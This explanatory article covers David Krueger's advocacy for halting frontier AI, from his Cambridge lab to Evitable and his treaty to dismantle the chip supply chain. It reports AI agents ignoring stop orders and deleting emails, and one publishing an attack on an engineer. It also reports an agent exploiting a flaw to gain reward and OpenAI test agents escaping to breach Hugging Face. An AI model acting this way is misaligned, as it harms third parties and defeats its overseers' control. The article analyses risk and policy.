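# David Krueger's public case for slowing and stopping frontier AI development

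## Krueger's lab, the open letters and his move into campaigning

David Krueger is an American machine learning professor who argues in public that AI may cause human extinction and that governments should stop companies from building more powerful systems. He is concerned with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. He worries most about superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at practically everything people do. He led a research group at the University of Cambridge from 2021, moved to the University of Montreal in 2024, and launched a campaigning nonprofit called Evitable in November 2025. He was worried about extinction before he held any of these posts, but what he asks governments to do about it has changed, so quotations from different years can give quite different impressions of him.

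### From Montreal to Cambridge and back

Krueger has told Canadian parliamentarians that he discovered deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, in 2012 through online lectures by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. He concluded that the method might produce superintelligence within a few decades, and in 2013 he went to Montreal to study under Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field. He was already worried that AI could cause human extinction, and he hoped to learn that the experts had good reasons not to worry. He said that hardly anyone had thought about it, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised the subject. He was recalling events from more than a decade earlier, but he had told much the same story in 2023 in *Facing AI extinction*, a comment for the magazine New Scientist.

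He stayed in Montreal until 2021, interning on Google DeepMind's AI safety team in 2018, and then became an assistant professor at Cambridge. His group there, the Krueger AI Safety Lab, worked on deep learning and on alignment, the attempt to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. In February 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, gave the group $200,000 for computing equipment. According to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *David Krueger*, the grantmakers funded the group because it had fewer than two GPUs (the chips that train neural networks) per member, none of them state of the art, and because it was one of the first independent alignment groups in Europe.

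One example of the lab's research is goal misgeneralization, which *What is David Krueger working on?* illustrates with a maze. The researchers trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the top right corner. During training, "reach the cheese" and "go to the top right" had produced the same behaviour and rewards, so the researchers could not have told from the agent's scores which of the two it had learned. The result interested people who worry about more capable systems because it showed that a designer can specify the goal correctly and still get a system that competently pursues another one.

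In the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger*, a profile from his Cambridge years, Krueger called the arrival of advanced AI "an unprecedented global coordination challenge" and wrote that technical research was unlikely to play a decisive role. His stated interests already extended beyond technical research before he became a campaigner. In a biography from the same period, he included governance among the kinds of work he cared about. Another biography, published with *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, which he co-wrote with Chan, Salganik and others, lists outreach and advocacy alongside his technical research.

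Krueger does not seem to have kept the lab's name when he joined Mila, the Montreal AI institute, in 2024. His Mila profile, *David Scott Krueger*, describes him as an individual professor with research interests much like his earlier ones, and does not mention the Krueger AI Safety Lab. Mila lists doctoral work with him and recent publications, so the research did continue. He is on leave from the faculty post for 2026 and is not taking new students.

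### Three open letters

Between 2023 and 2025, AI researchers and public figures signed three widely reported open letters about advanced AI. The signatories asked for different things in each letter, though people often confuse the three. Krueger's connection to each letter also differs.

The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810, called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The labs were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories also wanted regulators to track large pools of compute, the computing power (mainly advanced chips in data centres) used to train and run AI. They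 called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly.

In the March letter, "moratorium" means the same temporary halt, enforced by a government. Krueger now uses the word to mean an international halt to frontier AI development with no set end date. People who signed in 2023 did not agree to such a halt by signing.

Krueger very probably signed the letter calling for a pause. A blog's copy of the names, *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), lists "David Scott Krueger, University of Cambridge, Assistant Professor" at number 139. This evidence is imperfect because the institute did not verify signatures at first, and at least one prominent researcher, Yann LeCun, found his name among them without having signed. But Krueger's entry gives his correct post, and the call for a pause fits what he was writing that spring.

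Krueger signed the second letter, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released on 30 May 2023. It was a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Krueger among the AI scientists, as an assistant professor at Cambridge. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff confirmed each signatory by email or in person.

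Krueger also says he initiated this statement, a claim he made to the Canadian parliament and that Evitable, the organisation he runs, repeats in an appeal to donors. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety quoted only its own director, Dan Hendrycks, and did not mention Krueger's role. Press releases seldom record who had an idea first, so the omission is not evidence against him, but the claim comes from Krueger and his own organisation.

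The May statement deliberately committed its signatories to very little. The Center for AI Safety wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the sentence named no measures and nobody responsible for taking them. Someone who considers preventing extinction a global priority could conclude that governments should halt frontier AI, that they should license it, or that careful companies should hurry to build it before careless ones do. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic could therefore all sign while their companies went on training new models. Hypertext, a South African technology site, observed at the time that the signatories from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had not said they would stop. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of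 the Atomic Scientists, asked why people with such grave fears kept improving the technology, and suggested that it might be time to apply the brakes.

The statement's vagueness had some advantages. A commenter under the forum announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, preferred it to the March letter partly because a simple claim makes it easier to build a broad coalition. It was also short enough for Meyer (2023) to quote in full in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, where a journalist would normally quote an excerpt. Although the statement is the best-known document in Krueger's career as an advocate of stopping AI, it contains no request to stop AI development.

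The third letter came more than two years later. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support for it (plex, 2025, *Statement on Superintelligence*, reproduced on the day of release). The Future of Life Institute, which also organised this letter, gives the release date as 22 October 2025. It reported almost 65,000 signatures within weeks and 134,015 by 2026.

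It is unconfirmed whether Krueger signed. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported that members of Mila had signed, and he was a member of Mila, but that doesn't establish that he did.

The October demand is stricter than the March one in duration but narrower in scope. It has no time limit, only two conditions for ending, either of which might never be met. But it covers only superintelligence, so a company could support it and still train a stronger model next month, provided it did not regard that model as superintelligent. Krueger's moratorium would cover that model too. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected that the signatories had given no details of how a prohibition would work. Scott Alexander, a blogger, answered that statements of consensus are what move people to work out the details. The Center for AI Safety described the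 exchange in its newsletter. About two weeks after the letter appeared, Krueger proposed one such detail.

### How his own demand hardened

In the spring of 2023 Krueger was mostly trying to persuade his colleagues that the risk was real. In a New Scientist comment that April, written as a Cambridge professor, he asked why so many AI researchers dismissed it, and answered that the reasons were cultural and historical. After several waves of hype had come to nothing, he argued, researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and they regarded those who did ask as ignorant outsiders. He also wrote that many people might knowingly deploy a system with a 99 per cent chance of making them enormously rich and a 1 per cent chance of escaping their control and killing everyone. He now uses the term rogue AI for the second outcome, in which a system acts against human wishes and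 nobody can stop it any longer.

Later that year he joined the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce as a research director. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (since 2025 the AI Security Institute), one of the first state bodies to study the risks of advanced AI, and Krueger was on its founding team. In *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?*, a University of Cambridge interview of 1 November 2023, he called for better methods of evaluating AI systems. He wanted governments involved because developers were testing their own products, which he said let them "mark their own homework", and he wanted international governance while there was still time to establish it. He thought that staying in control of advanced AI would be incredibly difficult, but he did not ask anyone to stop building it.

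He left the institute in early 2024 after about six months, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, and has since called many of the field's methods "silly" and "BS". This later criticism does not show that he left in protest, but it does mark a change of mind, or at least of emphasis. In the Cambridge interview, he treated the immaturity of evaluation science as a reason to work on it. In his Canadian testimony, he told the committee that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe, and that no amount of money would change this in the foreseeable future. Someone who believes this has much less reason to work on improving tests.

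On 7 November 2025 Krueger, by then at Montreal, announced Evitable online in *AI is not inevitable* (Krueger, 2025). In it he openly proposed to "get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories used to produce them". His target is the compute supply chain, the firms, machines and factories that design and produce those chips. He wrote that the risk of people losing control of superintelligence was big and avoidable, but did not claim that they definitely would. He also wrote that he did not know if the chip plan was the best one, but had not heard a better one.

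In the same period, Krueger testified to the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons. The hearing was the committee's 25th meeting of the 45th Parliament, held after that Parliament opened in May 2025 and no later than March 2026. He introduced himself as a professor at Montreal and Mila. He said that superintelligence was about five years away if nobody acted, and that preventing it should be the top foreign policy priority of every nation, including Canada. He also warned that even if companies kept control of their AI systems, people could lose out as AI replaced them at work and in politics. This is usually called gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over work, decisions and institutions, without a sudden takeover.

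Krueger finally asked the committee for "immediate action to slow or pause AI development internationally", a milder request than one might expect. A few minutes earlier, he had mentioned removing the chips as one way to do it. Evitable likewise writes of "stopping or slowing" AI progress in one sentence and of an indefinite pause in another. Slowing, pausing and stopping are different policies, and Krueger switches between the terms rather freely. By September 2026, however, Evitable's position was an immediate and indefinite international moratorium, which leaves little room for the milder readings.

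Krueger's warnings grew stronger along with his demands. The 2023 statement listed extinction risk as "a global priority" alongside two others. In January 2026, when Krueger was chief executive of Evitable, his *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) put it above everything else. That year he said on the podcast For Humanity that the world had less than five years to change course, and he told Mattila that without such a change extinction was "more likely than not".

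While Krueger led the Cambridge group, his only documented call for a halt was his signature on the March 2023 letter, which asked for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The extinction statement also dates from those years, but it is not a call to stop. The proposal to eliminate advanced chips and the demand for a halt with no end date both came at least a year after he left Cambridge, so it is wrong to describe them as the position of a Cambridge professor, as people sometimes do.

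### Evitable

Krueger founded Evitable to counter the belief that nobody can stop AI, and its name reflects that purpose. He expects this belief to become the only remaining case against stopping AI as people come to accept the danger. Evitable says it exists "to inform and organize the public" about society-wide risks from AI and to end the race to superintelligence. Its core message, which it repeats to donors, is that AI "is not inevitable, it is a political choice".

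This approach depends on public support, for which there is some evidence. The Center for AI Safety reported that polling released with the October 2025 letter found about two in three US adults thought nobody should create superintelligence, at least until someone proves it safe and controllable. Answering a poll doesn't commit anyone to act, and Evitable's plan for 2026 was to turn that agreement into votes. It meant to begin with explanatory websites, videos and message testing, then build coalitions with other civic groups, and then make AI a prominent issue before the US midterm elections in November. It wanted the midterms to serve as a "referendum" on continued frontier AI development. It also planned a sister organisation that US tax law would allow to lobby more freely.

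Evitable's early staff came more from communications than from research. They were a publicist, a consultant from the firm Future Matters and an assistant, and Krueger's sister Gretchen, formerly of OpenAI, helped as a volunteer. Evitable believed it differed from groups with similar aims in its gentle introduction for people who do not think of themselves as activists, its hopeful framing and its founder's credentials. Krueger has produced much of the output himself, including opinion pieces in USA Today and the Guardian, broadcast interviews, and an appearance beside Senator Bernie Sanders at a Capitol Hill event in April 2026.

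Evitable told donors that it might do harm by polarising the issue along party lines or damaging the reputation of the wider AI safety community. It listed close association with other organisations and movements as one risk factor, and its funding is relevant to that risk. At the time of the appeal, Krueger had paid for everything himself, and private donors had tentatively promised $40,000. He expected further money from sources including the Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the three letters, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which had bought his Cambridge lab's computers.

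One supporter on Manifund, a website where donors pick projects to fund, argued that individual gifts would protect Evitable from the charge of being a fake grassroots movement. Another thought the number of donors mattered more than the amount. Manifund recorded an early withdrawal of $5,282, which came from four donations, including one of $5,000.

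## The argument from extinction risk to stopping now

Krueger has argued for stopping in testimony, opinion pieces and blog posts, and his wording varies. Reduced to its steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence.
2. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system.
3. Tests can show that a system is dangerous, but they cannot show that it is safe.
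4. Developers can align a system only approximately, and a small error could be fatal if the system is superintelligent.
5. Even if companies kept control of their systems, people would gradually lose their influence to AI.
6. Nobody can count on seeing the danger in time, and stopping gets harder every year.

Krueger concludes that governments should stop the development of more powerful AI now. His argument contains two separate routes to extinction. The claims about control, testing and alignment support the prediction of a sudden loss of control to rogue AI. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if someone solved the control problem, so a critic has to answer both. The conclusion also depends on probabilities and on the benefits and drawbacks of a halt, which none of the six steps includes.

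### Control, testing and alignment

Few people dispute that companies are trying to build superintelligence. Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Krueger went further before the Canadian parliament, describing the basic goal as making humans obsolete and taking all their jobs. The companies would reject that account of their motives, but his argument depends only on a serious chance that they succeed in building superintelligence.

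His claim about control rests on how developers make these systems. They train a frontier model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from the finished weights what the model will do in a new situation. Krueger calls such systems "grown" and points out that thousands of research papers have not solved the problem. That is a fair description of the present. He adds that we should not expect any amount of investment to solve it in the foreseeable future, but slow progress so far is only moderate evidence for that forecast.

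People can also control things they do not understand, by limiting what those things can reach and switching them off when they misbehave. Krueger replies that a system much smarter than its operators could pay or trick people into helping it get around those limits. He compares this to playing chess against a far better player, where you can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat you. The comparison holds if the system is far more capable than its operators in the real world and is working against them, but it is little help in predicting when AI will reach that point.

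Krueger (2026), writing in March as head of Evitable, cited three recent incidents in *Rogue AI is already here*. All involved AI agents, systems that take actions on a computer by themselves. One agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. Another deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, and ignored her orders to stop. A Chinese agent reportedly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and Krueger said nobody knew why. He thought these cases settled the debate about whether AI could go rogue. But Yue did stop her agent, by what he called the digital equivalent of pulling the plug, so it was not a rogue AI in the full sense. Her case is good evidence that agents disobey instructions, but much weaker evidence that people could not stop a stronger one.

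The claim about testing is the most secure of the six. Testers who get a model to do something dangerous know that it can, but if they fail, the model may lack the ability, they may not have found the right way to bring it out, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. Even if the model behaves honestly and the trials are independent, after *n* trials without a failure a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Krueger notes that other safety-critical industries demand failure rates of around one in a million, and supporting that figure by testing alone would take some three million trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble the situations that matter, and nobody can safely give a superintelligent system thousands of real opportunities to take over.

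However, no industry relies on tests alone. Engineers trust a bridge because they understand the forces on it and have built in a margin of safety. Krueger accepts this kind of reasoning in simple cases, such as a system trained only to play chess or Go, which he thinks is probably safe however well it plays. The limits of testing are therefore decisive only as long as researchers have no other grounds for confidence, so the argument again depends on his forecast about how well they will understand AI systems.

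Alignment errors can arise in at least two ways. A system may learn the wrong goal from correct rewards, as the cheese-seeking agent from Krueger's Cambridge lab did, or developers may reward the wrong thing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described an agent in OpenAI's training that was supposed to recreate a program but exploited a security flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and was rewarded for success. Such rewards can teach a model to cheat.

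Krueger fears that a superintelligent system with slightly wrong goals would redirect the resources people need to survive. This could happen if the system pursued its goals without limit and nobody could correct it. It need not happen after every error, since people with somewhat different values mostly manage to live together, and operators can fix many mistakes in a system that lets them correct it. Krueger told the Canadian committee that a small error "might" have this result, which is about as strong a claim as the premise supports.

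### Losing influence without a takeover

Krueger's other account of how AI could cause extinction comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), a paper he co-wrote with Kulveit, Douglas and others while he was at Montreal. They asked why economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. People steer these systems openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the systems also depend on human work and thought, and the paper's central claim is that this dependence protects people more than they realise, because they have never lived without it.

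Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their labour. Wages and other payments for labour make up around 60 per cent of US output. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human workers and close human oversight lose to companies that don't. Workers then no longer receive most of the income, and companies have less reason to produce what they need.

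Something similar happens to governments. They have had to give citizens schooling and political rights partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. In culture, an ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas without human followers, that limit disappears.

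Each loss makes the others harder to resist. A government could in principle protect workers from replacement, but companies that profit from replacing them can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and changing public opinion. This can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants, so Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

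Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Only absolute disempowerment leads towards extinction, and the researchers call that plausible without estimating its probability.

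Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this account each change strengthens the next and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, and he thinks their resistance could slow, divert or reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues did ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answered that companies' growing power would make this difficult. That explains why resistance might fail without showing that it will. Krueger's own campaign is an example of the opposition Jedlička has in mind. Krueger could answer that people must organise early, while employers and governments still need them.

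A moratorium on frontier development would also address gradual disempowerment less well than rogue AI. Companies would have to stop building stronger systems, but they could keep replacing people with the systems they already have. Whether that would be enough to disempower anyone depends on how capable AI is when the halt begins.

### How likely, and how soon

In his January essay, Krueger (2026) estimated that superintelligence was roughly five years away, as he did in his Canadian testimony. He also wrote that human disempowerment and extinction, whether sudden or gradual, were not guaranteed but "could be more likely than not". He did not derive either estimate from the premises, and he gave no timeframe for extinction. In September, Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported a starker warning that extinction was a matter of time if efforts to slow AI did not go far enough.

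Other specialists also consider the risk serious. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent, though he says he is not claiming precision. He thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) identifies him as Evan Hubinger. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now sees a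 "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

These estimates are judgements by people who have spent years discussing the same arguments with one another, so several high ones should not count as independent evidence. They still make it hard to dismiss Krueger's concern as one professor's eccentricity.

### Why he will not wait for a warning

Krueger gives four reasons for stopping frontier AI development now. Many people who accept that the risk is serious would let companies continue until the danger is clearer. In blog posts written since he left Cambridge, Krueger compares this to staying on a runaway train because nobody can see the cliff yet.

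One of Krueger's reasons for stopping now is that AI progress may jump. Researchers have found regular trends in how AI improves, known as scaling laws, but these concern particular measurements that may not capture what makes a system dangerous. The trends could also break if someone discovers a much better learning method, or if AI agents become good at acquiring energy and equipment and use them to speed up AI research. This argument rests on uncertainty, which also allows for slower progress than Krueger expects. But the fast cases deserve more weight if caution would only cause some delay when progress is slow, while fast progress could kill everyone.

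He also thinks people may not recognise dangerous abilities. Testers look for threats they can name, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but a very capable system might do harm in a way nobody had listed.

Another reason to act now is that an international agreement would take time. The United States would have to decide to stop, reach terms with China and perhaps a few others, and bring in the rest of the world. An American pause could come sooner, but it would last only until other countries caught up. If superintelligence is five years away and negotiations take three, governments have two years to begin them. They could wait much longer if it were fifteen years away, so this reason depends heavily on Krueger's timeline.

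His last reason is that stopping gets harder as companies grow richer, businesses come to depend on AI and chips accumulate. The point about chips is convincing, but political support for stopping can grow over the same period. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down, with support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Krueger welcomed such calls but told Vennavally-Rao that the plans were "not going far enough, fast enough". He expects that once people take the risk seriously, they will quickly go from indifference to demanding drastic action. If he is right, waiting has some political advantages, but relying on them means betting that opinion will shift before the danger arrives.

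### What OpenAI noticed in July 2026

An incident in July 2026 tested the claim that developers may not notice danger in time. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

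Axios reported that an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call investigated but decided not to stop the evaluation. OpenAI was slow to discover the attack, and its staff had underestimated a warning some weeks earlier. A plan to stop at the first clear sign of danger has to work even if a developer discovers an attack late or underestimates a warning. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that experts were concerned OpenAI had already crossed its own red lines.

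The incident supports Krueger's claim, with some limits. The agents were not superintelligent, the victim noticed the break-in within days, and OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring. OpenAI also paused some of its work and delayed a model, so the warning changed what the company did, but it did not lead to a general halt.

Krueger responded in *…but have the weights left the server?*, published that summer, by demanding that OpenAI demonstrate that the agents had not copied their weights to someone else's computer, where the model could go on running. He thought every company should have to do the same after every escape. He admitted that a copy "doesn't seem all that likely", but argued that independent experts should be able to check, however unlikely a copy was.

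Readers on the forum LessWrong raised several objections to *but have the weights left the server*. One saw no reason to believe that anyone had breached the weights, so the demand seemed unprompted. Others said that companies probably keep the weights on separate, better-protected machines from the ones where agents run code, which makes copying the weights much harder than escaping a test. Another pointed out that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had already asked for the agents' records. Another thought the demand was too narrow, since a system might use stolen credentials to keep running on OpenAI's own servers without moving its weights.

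Krueger replied that Delangue had not asked for this particular proof, that the burden was on OpenAI, and that someone would have to check whether the agents had tampered with the records. He also said he did not know computer security well.

On 1 September the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) stated that the weights had stayed on OpenAI's computers, which somebody could have unplugged. That is probably correct, but the agents had also got into some of OpenAI's internal systems, on 19 July according to Axios, which weakens the assumption that a barrier between machines would have held. At OpenAI's request, the outside investigators examined only the period from 7 to 13 July. Krueger's demand therefore seems reasonable as a rule for audits, even though the event he wanted to rule out was unlikely. Whether the weights left also matters for any plan to stop later, because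 switching off a company's computers does not stop a copy running elsewhere.

### The case for pausing later

The best argument against stopping now comes from people who share much of Krueger's concern. They say a pause is valuable because it gives safety researchers time, and that a year of research is worth more with stronger models, because researchers could study systems closer to the dangerous ones and use them as assistants. If governments will tolerate only a short pause, they should save it for when it would achieve the most. Meanwhile, people would keep benefiting from better AI.

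Krueger answers that this plan works only if someone knows where the danger begins, developers stop before they reach it, and the world keeps its ability to stop in the meantime. He is not optimistic about any of these.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how strong the reply is. Suppose stronger models would make safety research four times as productive, and each of the three conditions has an independent 70 per cent chance of holding. The chance that all three hold is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. A one-year pause taken later yields an average of 0.34 × 4, or about 1.4 years of research at today's rate, compared with one year for a pause taken now. Waiting is therefore better if only research time counts. But it also leaves a 66 per cent chance that at least one condition fails, which could lead to extinction, and a fairly modest gain in research doesn't justify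 that risk.

So Krueger's reply succeeds against a plan to keep going until the last safe moment. It is weaker against a plan to stop somewhat early, with a wide margin, while governments prepare the means of enforcement now, because that plan does not require anyone to know exactly where the danger begins. His own proposal also still has to meet some of the three conditions. Governments would still need the ability to stop, and he concedes that even if people start slowing down now, they can only hope to stop soon enough.

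There is a deeper disagreement about the purpose of a pause. Krueger wants a halt with no end date, so he does not have to choose the best time for a short one, and he doubts that any amount of research will make superintelligence safe in the foreseeable future. If he is right, speeding up research would achieve little. But if stronger models could help solve the control problem, an early halt might delay the solution as well as the danger. Irving, who has also worked on these questions inside companies and government, nevertheless wants a pause now. He expects the main disputes about AI's future to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course.

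### A 10 per cent risk

In a 2026 blog post, Krueger wrote that getting rid of advanced AI chips would clearly be worth it to avoid, for example, a 10 per cent chance of human extinction in the next ten years. His own estimate is higher, and the example is meant to persuade readers who are less worried than he is.

A 10 per cent risk of extinction over ten years is about 1.05 per cent a year if the yearly risk *r* is constant, since (1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.9. Constant risk is a simplification, because on Krueger's timeline most of the danger would come once superintelligence was close. In a population of 8.2 billion, a 10 per cent risk of extinction equals 820 million expected deaths. That figure averages a 90 per cent chance that AI does not cause extinction with a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies, and it leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

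The benefit of a government-imposed halt depends on how much it reduces the risk. Cutting the ten-year risk from 10 to 1 per cent would prevent 738 million of the 820 million expected deaths, while cutting it only to 9 per cent would prevent 82 million. A halt could even increase the risk if careful developers obeyed it and reckless ones carried on in secret.

A halt would also have drawbacks, such as lost income and slower medical research. Suppose that a ten-year halt delayed treatments that would have saved two million lives a year, or 20 million in all. To prevent as many expected deaths, the halt would have to lower the extinction risk by about a quarter of a percentage point. Even a poorly enforced halt could do this if the risk were 10 per cent. But a risk of 0.1 per cent amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths, so eliminating it entirely would not offset the 20 million deaths from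 delayed treatments.

The calculation also assumes that a halt removes risk instead of postponing it. If companies resumed after ten years under the same conditions, people would have gained a decade and whatever they learned in it, but they would then face much the same danger. So for someone who accepts the 10 per cent figure, the case for stopping depends mostly on whether governments could enforce and maintain a halt, which is why Krueger concentrates on chips.

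## The proposed treaty to dismantle the AI chip supply chain

Krueger had already proposed getting rid of advanced AI chips and their factories when he announced Evitable. In an April 2026 blog post, he described how governments could do this under an international treaty. He calls it "systematically dismantling the compute supply chain". He traces the idea to 2023, when he was at Cambridge and realised that AI progress had come to depend on trillions of dollars of investment in hardware. If progress needs that much hardware, governments can stop it by removing the hardware.

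### What governments would remove

Most advanced AI chips are in data centres, which need so much electricity and cooling that they are hard to hide. Krueger would remove those chips and close the factories (fabs) that make them. The leading AI hardware companies would have to shut down much of their business. He suggests that governments buy out the companies and pay people to hand in chips missing from official records, perhaps at well above the market price. Afterwards, governments might have to monitor people who had worked in the industry, in case they started again in secret.

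Krueger does not give a timetable or an order of removal. Closing the fabs first would make sense, since they would otherwise replace the chips governments removed. He thinks an agreement between the United States and China might be enough to bring in other countries, and he regards the United States as the main obstacle because it is so far ahead. Countries would need ways to check on one another, but he does not say what inspectors would do.

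The plan is feasible only because so few companies make the essential parts. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and it relies on optics from the German company Zeiss. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Krueger puts Samsung and Intel perhaps a few years behind TSMC, and China's SMIC further back, so a treaty would have to cover all three too.

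*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds two bottlenecks that Krueger does not mention. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging used in AI chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. It concludes that governments could halt production worldwide, and that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips because such factories are too large and complex.

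Krueger also names the mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, as the source of most high-quality silicon. The mines actually supply very pure quartz, which manufacturers use to make crucibles for melting silicon. Chipmakers of every kind depend on those crucibles, so closing the mines would affect phones, cars and hospital equipment as well as AI. A reader asked whether Krueger meant to close mines and all of TSMC, and the post is unclear on this. ASML's machines and high-bandwidth memory look like much better targets.

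### Between surveillance and uncontrolled spread

Krueger wrote the post after watching *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI safety. He was disappointed that the film offered only two choices. Governments could "lock it down" by spying on what everyone does with AI, or "let it rip" and risk terrorists using it to make biological weapons. Removing the chips is his third option. Governments have much less reason to monitor everyone's computers if hardly anyone has the hardware to build or run dangerous AI.

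He fears that without such a plan governments will end up with something worse. If dangerous AI gets gradually cheaper, they may tighten surveillance step by step. If a disaster takes them by surprise, they may bomb one another's data centres and start a world war. He admits that his plan becomes less effective as chipmaking knowledge spreads and downloadable models improve. Once dangerous AI no longer requires rare hardware, governments could not enforce the plan without the surveillance he wants to avoid.

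Nuclear arms control is the obvious precedent for his treaty. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* supports part of the comparison. A large training cluster is an industrial site that uses power, needs cooling and depends on a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors have something physical to look for. Chips also wear out, so a hidden stockpile of them would lose value faster than one of plutonium.

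But uranium has only two main uses in large quantities, bombs and electricity, and governments can control it without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let five nuclear powers keep their weapons while other countries promised not to acquire any. Krueger is asking the two leading AI powers to give up their own chips, which is closer to complete nuclear disarmament, something no government has achieved internationally. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb. The world has survived that failure, but it might not survive a similar failure of a chip treaty if one rogue superintelligence could kill everyone.

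### Whether stopping is easier than regulating

In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, Krueger argues that a halt is an easier way to reduce the risk to an acceptable level than requiring safety tests or regulating how people use AI. He is replying to people who often tell him that a halt is too hard and that governments should take those measures instead. He sets political difficulty aside and asks how the United States and China could enforce an agreement after making one.

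By comparison, a treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, is meant to halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs, used in training. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft requires monitoring of training runs above 10²² FLOP and prohibits any above 10²⁴. The limit for post-training, the further training of an existing model, is 10²³.

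Governments would have to find the existing chips under either treaty. Once nobody makes advanced chips, any new one is evidence of a violation, but if the fabs stay open, inspectors also have to follow every new chip from the factory to the data centre, and a government could divert a few at a time. Krueger imagines an American shipment going missing. Even if the Americans had lost it by accident, China would have to take their word for it, and the agreement might collapse.

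Governments that permit some AI must also decide which computations to allow. They could let people run existing models but ban further training. Krueger considers this a form of stopping, but doubts that it goes far enough, because people could use existing models to develop better tools and ways of combining them. Governments could ban such research too, but a user might split a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) supports him, arguing that because running a model takes relatively few chips, inspectors would have to monitor virtually every relevant cluster to be highly confident that nobody was using models for banned research.

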